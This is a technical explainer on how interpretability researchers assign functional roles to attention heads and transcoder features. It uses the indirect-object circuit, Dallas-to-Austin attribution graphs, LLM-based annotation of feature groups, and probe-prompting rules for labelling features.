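# How functional roles are assigned to attention heads and MLP features in transformer circuits

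## Transformer components, circuits and attribution graphs

Circuit analysis explains what a neural network does by examining its internal parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into steps a person can follow. A researcher starts with some behaviour of a language model, finds the parts that produced it, works out how they feed one another, and states what each one does. That statement is the part's functional role, a claim about what activates the part and what the part changes later in the computation. For example, a part's role might be to respond to mentions of Texas and raise the probability of "Austin". Researchers usually assign roles to attention heads and to the units inside MLP layers.

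### The parts of a transformer

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of *d* numbers, called its embedding. The embedding is the first value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back, so after the last layer the vector equals the embedding plus all the updates. A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

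Each layer only adds to the residual stream vector, so researchers can work out how much of a logit came from a particular component. These contributions are not quite independent, because the model normalises the vector before each layer uses it, rescaling it by a factor that depends on the whole vector.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each position separately and can't move information between them. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. If a sentence mentions Dallas, an MLP can add "Texas" to the vector at the Dallas position, but it can't move that information to the end of the sentence, where the model would use it.

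Attention heads do the moving. Each attention layer holds several of them (GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 heads in each of 12 layers), and each head has four weight matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, multiply these together into two, $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^\top$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. The QK matrix determines where the head attends. Take a query position *i*, whose vector the head will add to, and a key position *j* at or before it. The attention score between them is

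$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the (normalised) residual stream vectors at the two positions and $d_h$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. A softmax then turns the scores for one query position into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \le i} \exp(s_{ik})}$$

These weights, $A_{ij}$, are the attention pattern. The OV matrix determines what the head carries from the positions it attends to, and the head adds $\sum_{j} A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the residual stream at position *i*. Researchers call the two halves of the head the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

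The attention score is bilinear: it is linear in the query-side vector when the key side is held fixed, and vice versa. Both vectors are sums of many contributions, so the score splits exactly into one term for every pair of contributions, one from each side. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic work that most of the later methods build on, describes this decomposition as promising but notes that the number of pairs grows quadratically. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights is not linear. The weights must sum to one, so a head can attend less to "Dallas" just because another token's score rose. Once the attention pattern $A_{ij}$ is fixed, the rest of the head's computation is linear.

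### Circuits and the indirect-object example

Wang and colleagues treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In an older definition, which recent work has returned to, the nodes are features (meaningful directions in the model's activations) rather than whole components.

"Interpretability in the Wild" tests what a circuit does alone by ablating everything outside it. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average, to see how the model's output changes. The paper found that setting outputs to zero gave noisy results, probably because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones. It instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. These averages preserved the information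 that a head was passing on a name, but not which name it was.

In the indirect object identification task, GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit for this task has 26 attention heads in seven classes, which together implement a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

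| Class of head | Where it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | The token after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | The second "John", attending to the first | Signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | The second "John", attending to the token after the first | Gives the same signal by another route |
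| S-Inhibition | The last position, attending to the second "John" | Lowers the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
| Name Mover | The last position, attending to earlier names, mostly "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative Name Mover | As for the Name Movers | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | The last position, once the Name Movers are gone | Takes over their job |

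The case for the Name Mover label illustrates the evidence such a claim needs, covering both where the heads attend and what they copy. Wang and colleagues used path patching, which swaps in activations from a different input along one chosen route through the model, and found that three heads near the end have a large positive effect on the logits. Those heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. To test copying separately, they passed name tokens through each head's OV circuit as if the head had attended to nothing else, and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with under 20% for an average head.

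Wang and colleagues' circuit became the standard example of a labelled circuit. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) call it "the canonical worked example of head-level circuit discovery" in *HydraHead*, an attempt to build cheaper attention layers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the same task and model, partly because the right answer is a single token and success is easy to score. But the circuit is not a complete explanation. Wang and colleagues wanted it to do the task as well as the whole model, include everything the model uses for the task, and contain nothing irrelevant, and it failed the hardest versions of their tests.

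The best-known oddity is the Backup Name Movers, heads that normally do not move the name to the output and start doing so only after researchers ablate the regular Name Movers. This tendency of later components to compensate for a missing earlier one is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look dispensable when it is ablated.

An induction head's role can be described correctly at different scopes. Over ordinary text, the head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to whatever followed it, and predicts that the same thing will follow again. In this circuit, induction heads flag a repeated name. A role on one prompt is a claim about what a component contributed to one output, while a role over all text is a claim about what it does wherever it is active. A researcher can have excellent evidence for the first claim and almost none for the second.

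Wang and colleagues left the MLPs out of their circuit after checking that the model could still do the task without any single MLP except the first. But when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer at once, the model could no longer do the task. The later MLPs therefore contribute something that a circuit of attention heads cannot show.

### Sparse features: SAEs and transcoders

The natural unit inside an MLP is the neuron, but neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

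Sparse dictionaries try to undo the spreading. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for this kind of work, give the general form. A small auxiliary network takes in activations *h* from one place in the model and computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

where *f* allows no negative values and $\hat{h}'$ approximates the activations at some target place. Each entry of *z* is a feature. There are many more features than dimensions in *h*, often 32 times as many, and training penalises the network for having many of them active at once. The hope, which holds up often enough to be useful, is that each feature then responds to one recognisable thing. To find out what that thing is, people look at the texts that activate the feature most and at the tokens whose logits it most raises or lowers.

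A dictionary that reconstructs its own input is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. One that predicts an MLP's output from its input is a transcoder. The difference matters for tracing causes because an SAE describes the model's state at only one point, so connecting a feature before an MLP to one after it still requires accounting for the MLP's nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP layer, so its features link the layer's input to its output.

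Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s output is then a sum over all the feature layers so far:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

with $a^{\ell'}$ the feature activations at layer $\ell'$. This makes for shorter explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each boosting the next, and the cross-layer version collapsed all of them into features at layer 1. Something goes missing in the process. In the per-layer graph the Copenhagen features set off a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforce each other through several layers. If the original model does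 that too, the shorter graph hides it.

None of these dictionaries is perfect. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and left a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features and 235 active per token, the error was 21.7%. (Raw neurons can also serve as the units of a graph, and some of the newer grouping methods use them.)

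### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at its output on a single prompt. The standard demonstration is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a competent model completes with "Austin". The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the question is whether the model infers Texas from Dallas and then Austin from Texas, or has memorised an association between Dallas and Austin. Ameisen and colleagues construct the graph as follows.

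The first step in building an attribution graph is to replace every MLP layer with transcoder features that imitate it. The resulting replacement model, run by itself, is a rather rough copy of the original. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, its most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts. These prompts were chosen so that the original model predicted the next token correctly but with under 80% confidence.

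The next step is to compute the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction at each layer and position of the prompt, and add it back as a constant. These constants become error nodes in the graph, which feed other nodes but have no inputs and can't be interpreted. With them, the replacement model exactly reproduces every activation and logit of the original, but only on this prompt.

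The third step is to freeze the nonlinearities outside the features, so attention patterns and normalisation factors keep the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. The heads still carry information between positions through their OV circuits, but the graph does not show why they attended where they did.

With all that fixed, the effect of one feature on the input to another is linear, and one can calculate it exactly. For a source feature *s* with activation $a_s$, at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature *t* at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge weight is

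$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\,\ell \,\to\, c_t,\,\ell_t}\; W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

In the formula, the decoder vector $W_{dec,s}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and the encoder vector $W_{enc,t}$ is the direction the target responds to. The matrix $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ describes how the frozen model carries a change from the source to the target, and it is a sum over paths. At each layer, a path either stays at the same position in the residual stream or moves to another position through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight observed on the prompt. One edge can therefore combine the effects of many heads.

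The edges into a feature add up to its preactivation, the input to its activation function, so the graph is a decomposition rather than a set of correlations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) specify in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the direct effects are exact, conditional on the attention patterns and the normalisation. One backward pass through the model gives all the edges into one target, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features. The nodes of the finished graph are token embeddings, features, errors and output logits. The circuit-tracer library keeps the ten most likely output tokens, or fewer if fewer already cover 95% of the probability.

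The last step is pruning, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale, so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Call the resulting matrix *A*, with targets as rows and sources as columns. The total influence of one node on another, over routes of every length, is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

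As an invented example, suppose the Texas features supply half the input of a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 40% of the input of the Austin logit. This two-step route from Texas to the logit has strength 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and *B* sums the strengths of all the routes between them. The algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the logits and keeps the top ones that together account for 80% of the total, then does the same for edges with a threshold of 98%. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Because the calculation uses absolute values, a feature that lowers the answer's logit counts as much as one that raises it.

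The authors are open about the thresholds being arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, they report what different choices cost:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

### Completeness and replacement

The completeness score in that table is one of a pair that researchers use to say how much of the model's computation a graph has captured. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) restates both definitions compactly. Completeness looks at the inputs of each node and takes the fraction that comes from features or tokens as opposed to error nodes, averaged over the graph with each node weighted by its influence on the logit. If $I_t$ is the influence of node *t* and $e_t$ is the share of its input that comes from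 errors,

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score is the fraction of paths to the logits, weighted by strength, that run from tokens entirely through features. It is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the logit ends at a token, if each step chooses an input with probability equal to its share of the total input strength. Every walk ends at either a token or an error node, because only those have no inputs.

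Replacement is the harsher score, since a single error node anywhere along a path spoils it. Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for one prompt, which the model completes with "telephone". Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, and per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. Longer paths in the per-layer graph would explain why the two methods differ so much more on replacement than on completeness. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If each step back has a 0.80 chance of avoiding an error, 2.3 steps leave about 0.60, and 3.7 steps at 0.78 leave about 0.40, both close to the reported replacement scores. Mixing two prompts is crude, and the closeness may be partly luck, but it suggests that much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders on replacement comes from their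 shorter paths.

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better scores, either. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs*, the dictionary that scored highest on both measures had a slightly higher per-token reconstruction error than another dictionary (0.167 against 0.162), and the paper leaves the reason open.

Pruning a graph or selecting part of it lowers its scores, because the discarded nodes count as errors. The scores cannot establish that the original model computes its answer in the way the graph depicts, which has to be tested by intervention. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graph's predictions. They also perturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the two had changed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but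 the discrepancies compounded in later layers. The graphs are therefore a decent guide to nearby effects but less reliable for distant ones.

### The two steps from Dallas to Austin

The graphs for the Dallas prompt contain Texas as an intermediate step. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *ADAG* that separate analyses of Claude Haiku, a second closed model and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct found very similar circuitry, in which the model first recalls the state that contains the city and then recalls that state's capital. Hanna and colleagues also found it in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. In their graph, features for Texas are active at the word "Dallas". Attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where other features promote the names of capital cities.

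They tested the Texas step by steering, which means scaling a feature's activation up or down, or switching on one that was off, and watching the output. They traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found the corresponding features for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. The top prediction changed from Austin to Sacramento. With the wording "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the probability of Austin fell from 0.44 to 0.09, while that of Sacramento rose to 0.30. This change would not be expected if the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

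Those multipliers are large. Ameisen and colleagues also found that setting features to zero was often too weak to change an output, so they had to use negative multiples. Their explanation, that an intervention reaches only part of the mechanism, is plausible. It also means that a successful steering experiment shows what a group of features can do under a strong intervention, but doesn't measure how much the group contributed on the original prompt.

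### From one prompt to all text

The Dallas graph supports claims about the Dallas prompt. To get from there to a feature's role over all text, one would like connections that do not depend on the prompt, and for the part of an edge that runs straight through the residual stream these exist. The virtual weight between two features is the inner product of everything the source adds before the target's layer with the target's encoder vector:

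$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec}^{s,\ell},\; W_{enc}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Multiplying the virtual weight by the source feature's activation gives that weight's contribution to the edge on a given prompt. Interference makes virtual weights hard to interpret. Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost every pair has some virtual weight, sometimes a large one, even if the two are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of them had no visible relation to games.

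To address this, they rescale each weight by how the two features behave together on real text, multiplying $V_{ij}$ by $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$, where *i* is the source and *j* the target. Many more of the connections then made sense. But the correction depends so heavily on co-activation statistics that some tiny weights end up ranked highest. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is seldom active alongside it, and it omits all interactions through attention heads. For most purposes, researchers are left with single-prompt graphs and the list of texts on which a feature is active.

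The list of example texts can mislead. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues took one feature to stand for "the sum ends in 5", judging by what came after it in the example texts. They then plotted its activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that it detected the narrower case of a number ending in 6 added to a number ending in 9. Such an exhaustive check is possible for arithmetic but not for most of language.

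### Why features need grouping

Even after pruning, attribution graphs are large and slow to read by hand. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, say a typical Gemma-2-2B graph for a short factual prompt has 600 to 5,000 features, and their own graph of the Dallas prompt had 1,182. They cite a figure of about two hours for an experienced person to read one graph. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, say a full annotation takes one to two researcher-hours.

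Patel and colleagues pruned the Dallas graph more heavily, to 42 features, by keeping only the nodes that account for the first 40% of the influence.

The alternative is to group features that do the same job into a supernode, which is treated as one node. The acronym example in *Circuit Tracing* shows why this is reasonable. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". Three separate features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so they can be treated as one feature on this prompt even though they differ over text in general.

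Large dictionaries tend to split a concept into narrow pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A real "say 'during'" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and the features seemed to get narrower as the dictionary grew. If the model represents what a person would call "say 'during'", that concept appears in the graph only as a group of features.

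For the Dallas prompt, Hanna and colleagues sorted features by hand under labels such as "capital", "state", "Texas" and "say a capital city". Birardi and Paulo count 21 features in five groups in the public version of that graph, and give it a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The diagram of Dallas, Texas and Austin therefore covers much of the input to its most important nodes, but 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes at some point through something without a label. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their own hand-picked diagrams this way because such diagrams leave out necessary but dull parts, such as features that register that the prompt is a maths problem.

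They grouped features that were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output, or had similar edges, depending on the point they wanted to make about the prompt. They generally wanted the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. Some groups included polysemantic features. For example, one member of the "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by the graph's adjacency matrix, but no automatic method covered the range of groupings they needed, so they kept grouping features by hand.

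## Grouping MLP features by the text they respond to

A researcher grouping features by hand starts with a single feature and a record of where it was active, and how strongly, when the dictionary was run over a large collection of documents. Hanna and colleagues describe the usual display, which sorts these activations into bands by strength and shows sample texts from each. It also lists the tokens the feature most promotes and suppresses. The top band is usually the most informative. In the graph for "The keys on the cabinet", for example, one feature is strongest at the end of plural subjects, so "plural subject" would be a natural label.

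The annotator does the rest of the work in a browser interface, which also lists each node's strongest inputs and outputs. They write a label, pin the features worth keeping, and merge those that seem to do the same job into a supernode. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts these graphs and example texts for each feature, also lets users steer a whole supernode at once. In the Dallas graph that Hanna and colleagues published there, the "Texas" supernode has six features, spread from layer 4 to layer 20 and all active at the word "Dallas", while the "state" supernode has two.

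Steering experiments can support groups made this way. Hanna and colleagues traced the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Fact: Michael Jordan plays) and labelled 13 features "Spanish / non-English text", separately from the features for basketball and for sports in general. When they multiplied the Spanish features by −2 during generation, the model wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics" instead of "baloncesto en la NBA". The continuation changed language but was still about basketball, as one would expect if the two groups have different roles.

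The procedure does not specify how similar two features must look to belong in the same group. Hanna and colleagues call the labelling and grouping "highly manual" and note that there is no agreed way to evaluate the labels.

### Giving the descriptions to a language model

The simplest way to automate this is to have a language model read the same evidence and sort the features. Patel and colleagues did this for Gemma-2-2B, using per-layer transcoders to obtain the features and GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to annotate them.

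The pipeline first describes each feature separately. GPT-5 mini receives five texts that activate the feature, with the active words marked, plus the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It is instructed to name the concept if the marked words are content words, and to write "say X" if they are structural words such as "in" or "the" and the same kind of word, X, keeps following them. This separates features that represent a concept from features that promote one. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is active on prepositions and articles before place names and promotes Washington, Beijing and Canberra, so it is described as "say capital city". Another responds to the word "capital" in writing about loans and markets and is described as "capital (economics)".

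GPT-5 mini then groups the descriptions in three phases, with the original prompt and the studied model's three most likely next tokens as context throughout. It first receives the 50 most influential features, proposes named groups (supernodes), and assigns each feature to a group or leaves it ungrouped. Next it receives the remaining features in batches of 50 and assigns each to an existing group or to none. It can also create new groups at this stage, but it is instructed to do so rarely. In the last phase it reviews the whole grouping, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups unrelated to the prompt.

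The instructions include many assumptions about what makes a group useful. Features for "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas" must go in separate groups because they have different effects. Features for grammatical patterns stay ungrouped unless the prompt is about grammar. The prompt also determines how fine the groups should be. For the Dallas question, features for neighbouring Southern states might share one supernode, while those for Texas go in a separate one.

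Patel and colleagues compared automatic supernodes with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated for the circuit-tracer library. A language model wrote a description of each supernode, and a judge model then did two tests. In feature detection, the judge is given the supernode's description and ten feature descriptions, and must pick the one that belongs to the group. In text detection, it is given ten texts and must pick the five that activate members of the group. The pipeline can stop after any number of features, so automatic and human supernodes can be compared at similar sizes.

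| Grouping | Features grouped per graph | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, top 200 features | 88.5 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | not reported | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Chance | n/a | 10% | 50% |

People and the pipeline do about equally well on text detection, though with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups came out very slightly ahead (72.0% against 70.9%). The pipeline's lead on feature detection is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-5 mini sorted the features by their written descriptions and the test then asks whether the descriptions match. People could also see the graph, and may have grouped some features by what they connect to. Patel and colleagues drew the test's wrong answers from the ungrouped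 features of the same graph. A person who pins 34 features leaves many relevant ones ungrouped, and these make confusing wrong answers, whereas the full pipeline leaves mostly features that it has rejected as irrelevant. This probably accounts for some of the jump from 82% to 93% when the pipeline goes through the whole graph.

The second test used questions where the expected intermediate step is known. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries, and checked whether the pipeline produced a supernode for the state or country. It did in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the pruned graph contained suitable features but the pipeline failed to group them, and in the third the graph contained no suitable features.

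They then steered the supernodes. Setting an intermediate supernode to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling it raised that probability, including on prompts that the model normally gets wrong. This is good evidence that the groups matter to the answer, but weaker evidence that the labels are right, since Patel and colleagues did not report steering random groups of the same size for comparison. The 97 should also be read with caution, because GPT-5 mini knows that Dallas is in Texas and is told to preserve intermediate reasoning steps. The instructions also require names to come from the feature descriptions, but a stronger test would include many graphs with no intermediate step to find, and only one turned up here.

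Automatic annotation costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one of about 585 features, compared with an hour or two of a researcher's time. This makes it practical to annotate graphs without knowing whether they are worth reading. Patel and colleagues did this for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had a larger model rate the annotated graphs for interest, and read the ten best themselves. They found two interesting. In one, the prompt describes a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continues with "Fork". The graph has supernodes for rivers although the prompt never mentions water, and when the model kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues take this as a sign of planning.

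### Where descriptions are too coarse

Arithmetic shows the limits of this approach. Earlier circuit studies had found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one that handles single digits exactly and another that estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition prompts to see whether the supernodes would reflect these two routes.

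For "114+405=" and similar prompts, the feature groups, called supernodes, had names like "plus sign", "digit tokens" and "year digits". A judge model classified 65% of the 1,885 supernode names as referring to a token in the prompt, 29% as referring to a number to be output, and only 12 names as referring to an arithmetic mechanism.

The same kind of groups still scored 87% on feature detection and 70% on text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that the detection scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals anything about the computation. That seems right, and it also applies to the comparison with human annotators. A group called "plus sign" is coherent, but five example texts rarely show the pattern that matters in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues had also misread an addition feature when they relied on its example texts.

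The method is also less effective on raw neurons. Patel and colleagues rebuilt the 100 capital graphs with MLP neurons as nodes. They wrote two descriptions for each neuron, because its activation can be positive or negative and different text may trigger each sign. The pipeline grouped 21.6% of the neurons, compared with 60.2% of the transcoder features. The Burlington graph had a Vermont supernode when built from transcoder features but not when built from neurons. It is hard to tell from these results whether neurons lack clean roles or have roles that example texts fail to show.

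Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline ignores each feature's layer, position and influence on other features. Arora and colleagues use that influence, clustering neurons by their attribution profiles, as a later section describes. Birardi and Paulo still rely on text but choose it to suit the prompt.

### Probe prompting

Birardi and Paulo use probe prompting because a feature's activation on a single prompt is ambiguous. A feature active at the word "is" in the Dallas prompt may detect "is", or it may promote whatever the model is about to say. A large collection of documents will show what the feature does in general, but an annotator wants to know what it does on prompts like this one. The method therefore measures each feature's activation on a few short prompts about the same concepts and assigns its role by fixed rules. Birardi and Paulo first described the method in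 2025, and the version here is their June 2026 revision.

The method starts with an attribution graph and keeps the most influential features that together account for 95% of the total influence, which leaves 200 to 700 features in the batch experiments. A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five probe prompts about them, with wording close to the original. Two of the probes for the Dallas prompt are "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". The researchers then measure every feature at every token of every probe.

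The rules depend on a division of tokens into function words and content words. Birardi and Paulo use a fixed list of 87 English function words, such as "is", "the", "of" and "which". From the measurements they compute a short set of numbers for each feature, which they call its cross-prompt activation signature:

- Peak consistency is the fraction of probes in which the feature peaks on its most common peak token.
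- The number of distinct peaks counts the different tokens on which it peaks, over the probes where it is active.
- The function-word share is the fraction of active probes in which the peak falls on a function word. A confidence value goes with it.
- The content-word share is one minus the function-word share.
- Sparsity is the median over active probes of (peak − mean) / peak, using the feature's activations at all the tokens of a probe. It is low when the feature is active more or less everywhere.

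The remaining number compares the feature's strongest activation on a function word, $m_{func}$, with its strongest on a content word, $m_{sem}$:

$$D = 100 \cdot \frac{m_{func} - m_{sem}}{m_{max}}$$

where $m_{max}$ is its strongest activation anywhere. A feature that reaches 60 on "is" and never more than 15 on a content word has *D* = 75.

The rules assign one of four roles. They run in order, and the first one that fits decides.

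| Order | Role | Rule | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic-Dictionary | Peak consistency at least 0.80, and at most one distinct peak | Detects one particular word |
| 2 | Say-X | *D* at least 50, function-word confidence at least 0.90, and layer 7 or later | Promotes a word that is about to come |
| 3 | Relationship | Sparsity below 0.45 | Active diffusely, for a relation or context |
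| 4 | Semantic-Concept | Layer 3 or earlier, or content-word share at least 0.50, or *D* below 50 | Responds to a family of related words |
| 5 | Review | Anything left over | None; the method discards these |

Semantic-Dictionary features include a layer-0 feature that activates on "iPhone" in every probe containing the word. Semantic-Concept features include a layer-4 feature that responds to "Edward", "Hopper" and pieces of "Nighthawks", the title of a Hopper painting.

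The fourth rule is close to a catch-all, because a feature that reaches it needs to meet only one of three fairly weak conditions. Features that qualify only because they are in an early layer appear in the results as Semantic-Dictionary features, even though their peaks are not consistent. The layer condition for Say-X is also looser than the paper's wording. The paper places these features in the later half of the network, but layer 7 is in the first third of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers.

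### The feature at "is"

A feature in layer 20 illustrates the rules. On the Dallas prompt, it is active only at the final "is", with a weak activation of 3.6. An annotator who had only this evidence might reasonably call it a detector for "is".

The feature is inactive on three of the five probes, although two of those contain "is" right before the name of a place. In "The capital city of Texas is Austin", it reaches 26.3 at "is". The remaining probe defines a capital as the city that serves as a state's seat of government, and the feature is active at several function words in it. Its highest value, about 63, is on "the" right before "capital", but the feature is never active on "capital" itself.

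The first rule doesn't apply, because the feature peaks on "is" in one probe and on "the" in another. (Taken literally, this rule doesn't require the repeated token to be a content word, so a feature that always peaked on "is" would count as a dictionary feature.) The second rule does apply. The feature has no activity on content words, so *D* is 100. All its peaks fall on function words, and layer 20 is late enough. The role is therefore Say-X.

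To find X in the label "Say (X)", the method looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens of the function word where activation peaks. It searches forwards from "is", "the" and most prepositions, backwards from "of" and the possessive "'s", and in both directions from conjunctions. The next content word after the "the" with the highest activation is "capital", so the method labels the feature "Say (capital)".

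The probes rule out that the feature simply detects "is", but they show less clearly what it promotes. One probe with a strong response decided the label, but in the Dallas prompt and the Texas probe, the next word is "Austin", the name of a capital rather than the word "capital". "Say the name of a capital city" would fit those two cases better, and the people who annotated the same graph by hand had a group with almost that name.

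### Naming and merging

The method names each semantic feature after the content word on which it is most active, such as "Texas". It names relationship features the same way, but in the form "(containing) related". It groups features with the same role and name into a supernode, and leaves out any feature whose role or name is stable on fewer than 60% of the probes.

For the Dallas prompt, this puts 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". The resulting graph scores 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement, compared with 0.70 and 0.30 for the hand-made version. But the graph contains about 20 times as many features, which by itself tends to raise both scores, so the comparison is weak evidence about the quality of the groups.

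Birardi and Paulo tuned the thresholds on a few pilot graphs and then fixed them. They list the lack of a formal sensitivity test as a limitation, but their appendix does report a check in which moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of about 8,000 features. This stability doesn't make the roles natural categories. When Birardi and Paulo clustered the signatures without using the rules, the best number of clusters was 8, 10 or 13, depending on the method. They describe their four roles as a deliberately coarse grouping of a finer structure. The rules also depend on the language. The labels on a French prompt were incoherent until Birardi and Paulo added French function words to the list.

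The group names are less stable than the roles. Birardi and Paulo compared the graph for Dallas with the one for Oakland. The two graphs share 119 features that have the same group in both, and these account for about half of the influence in each graph. Another 29 shared features belong to differently named groups, and 15 of these changed from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". Those 15 features presumably help to output whichever capital city the prompt calls for, so "Say (Austin)" is a fair description of what they do on the Dallas prompt but not of what they do in general.

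### The entity-swap test

The labels came from activations alone, so Birardi and Paulo tested them by intervention. If the supernodes for Indiana represent Indiana in the computation, suppressing them and amplifying the supernodes for Minnesota should make the model answer with Minnesota's capital. They built graphs for entities in four domains and tried to swap every entity for every other in its domain, for a total of 44,596 interventions.

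The questions in each domain have two steps, so features can be taken from three fields. In the US domain, the input field is the city, the intermediate field is the state and the answer field is the capital. In the same order, the fields are character, book and author in Books; product, company and founder in Products; and painting, painter and the painter's first name in Paintings.

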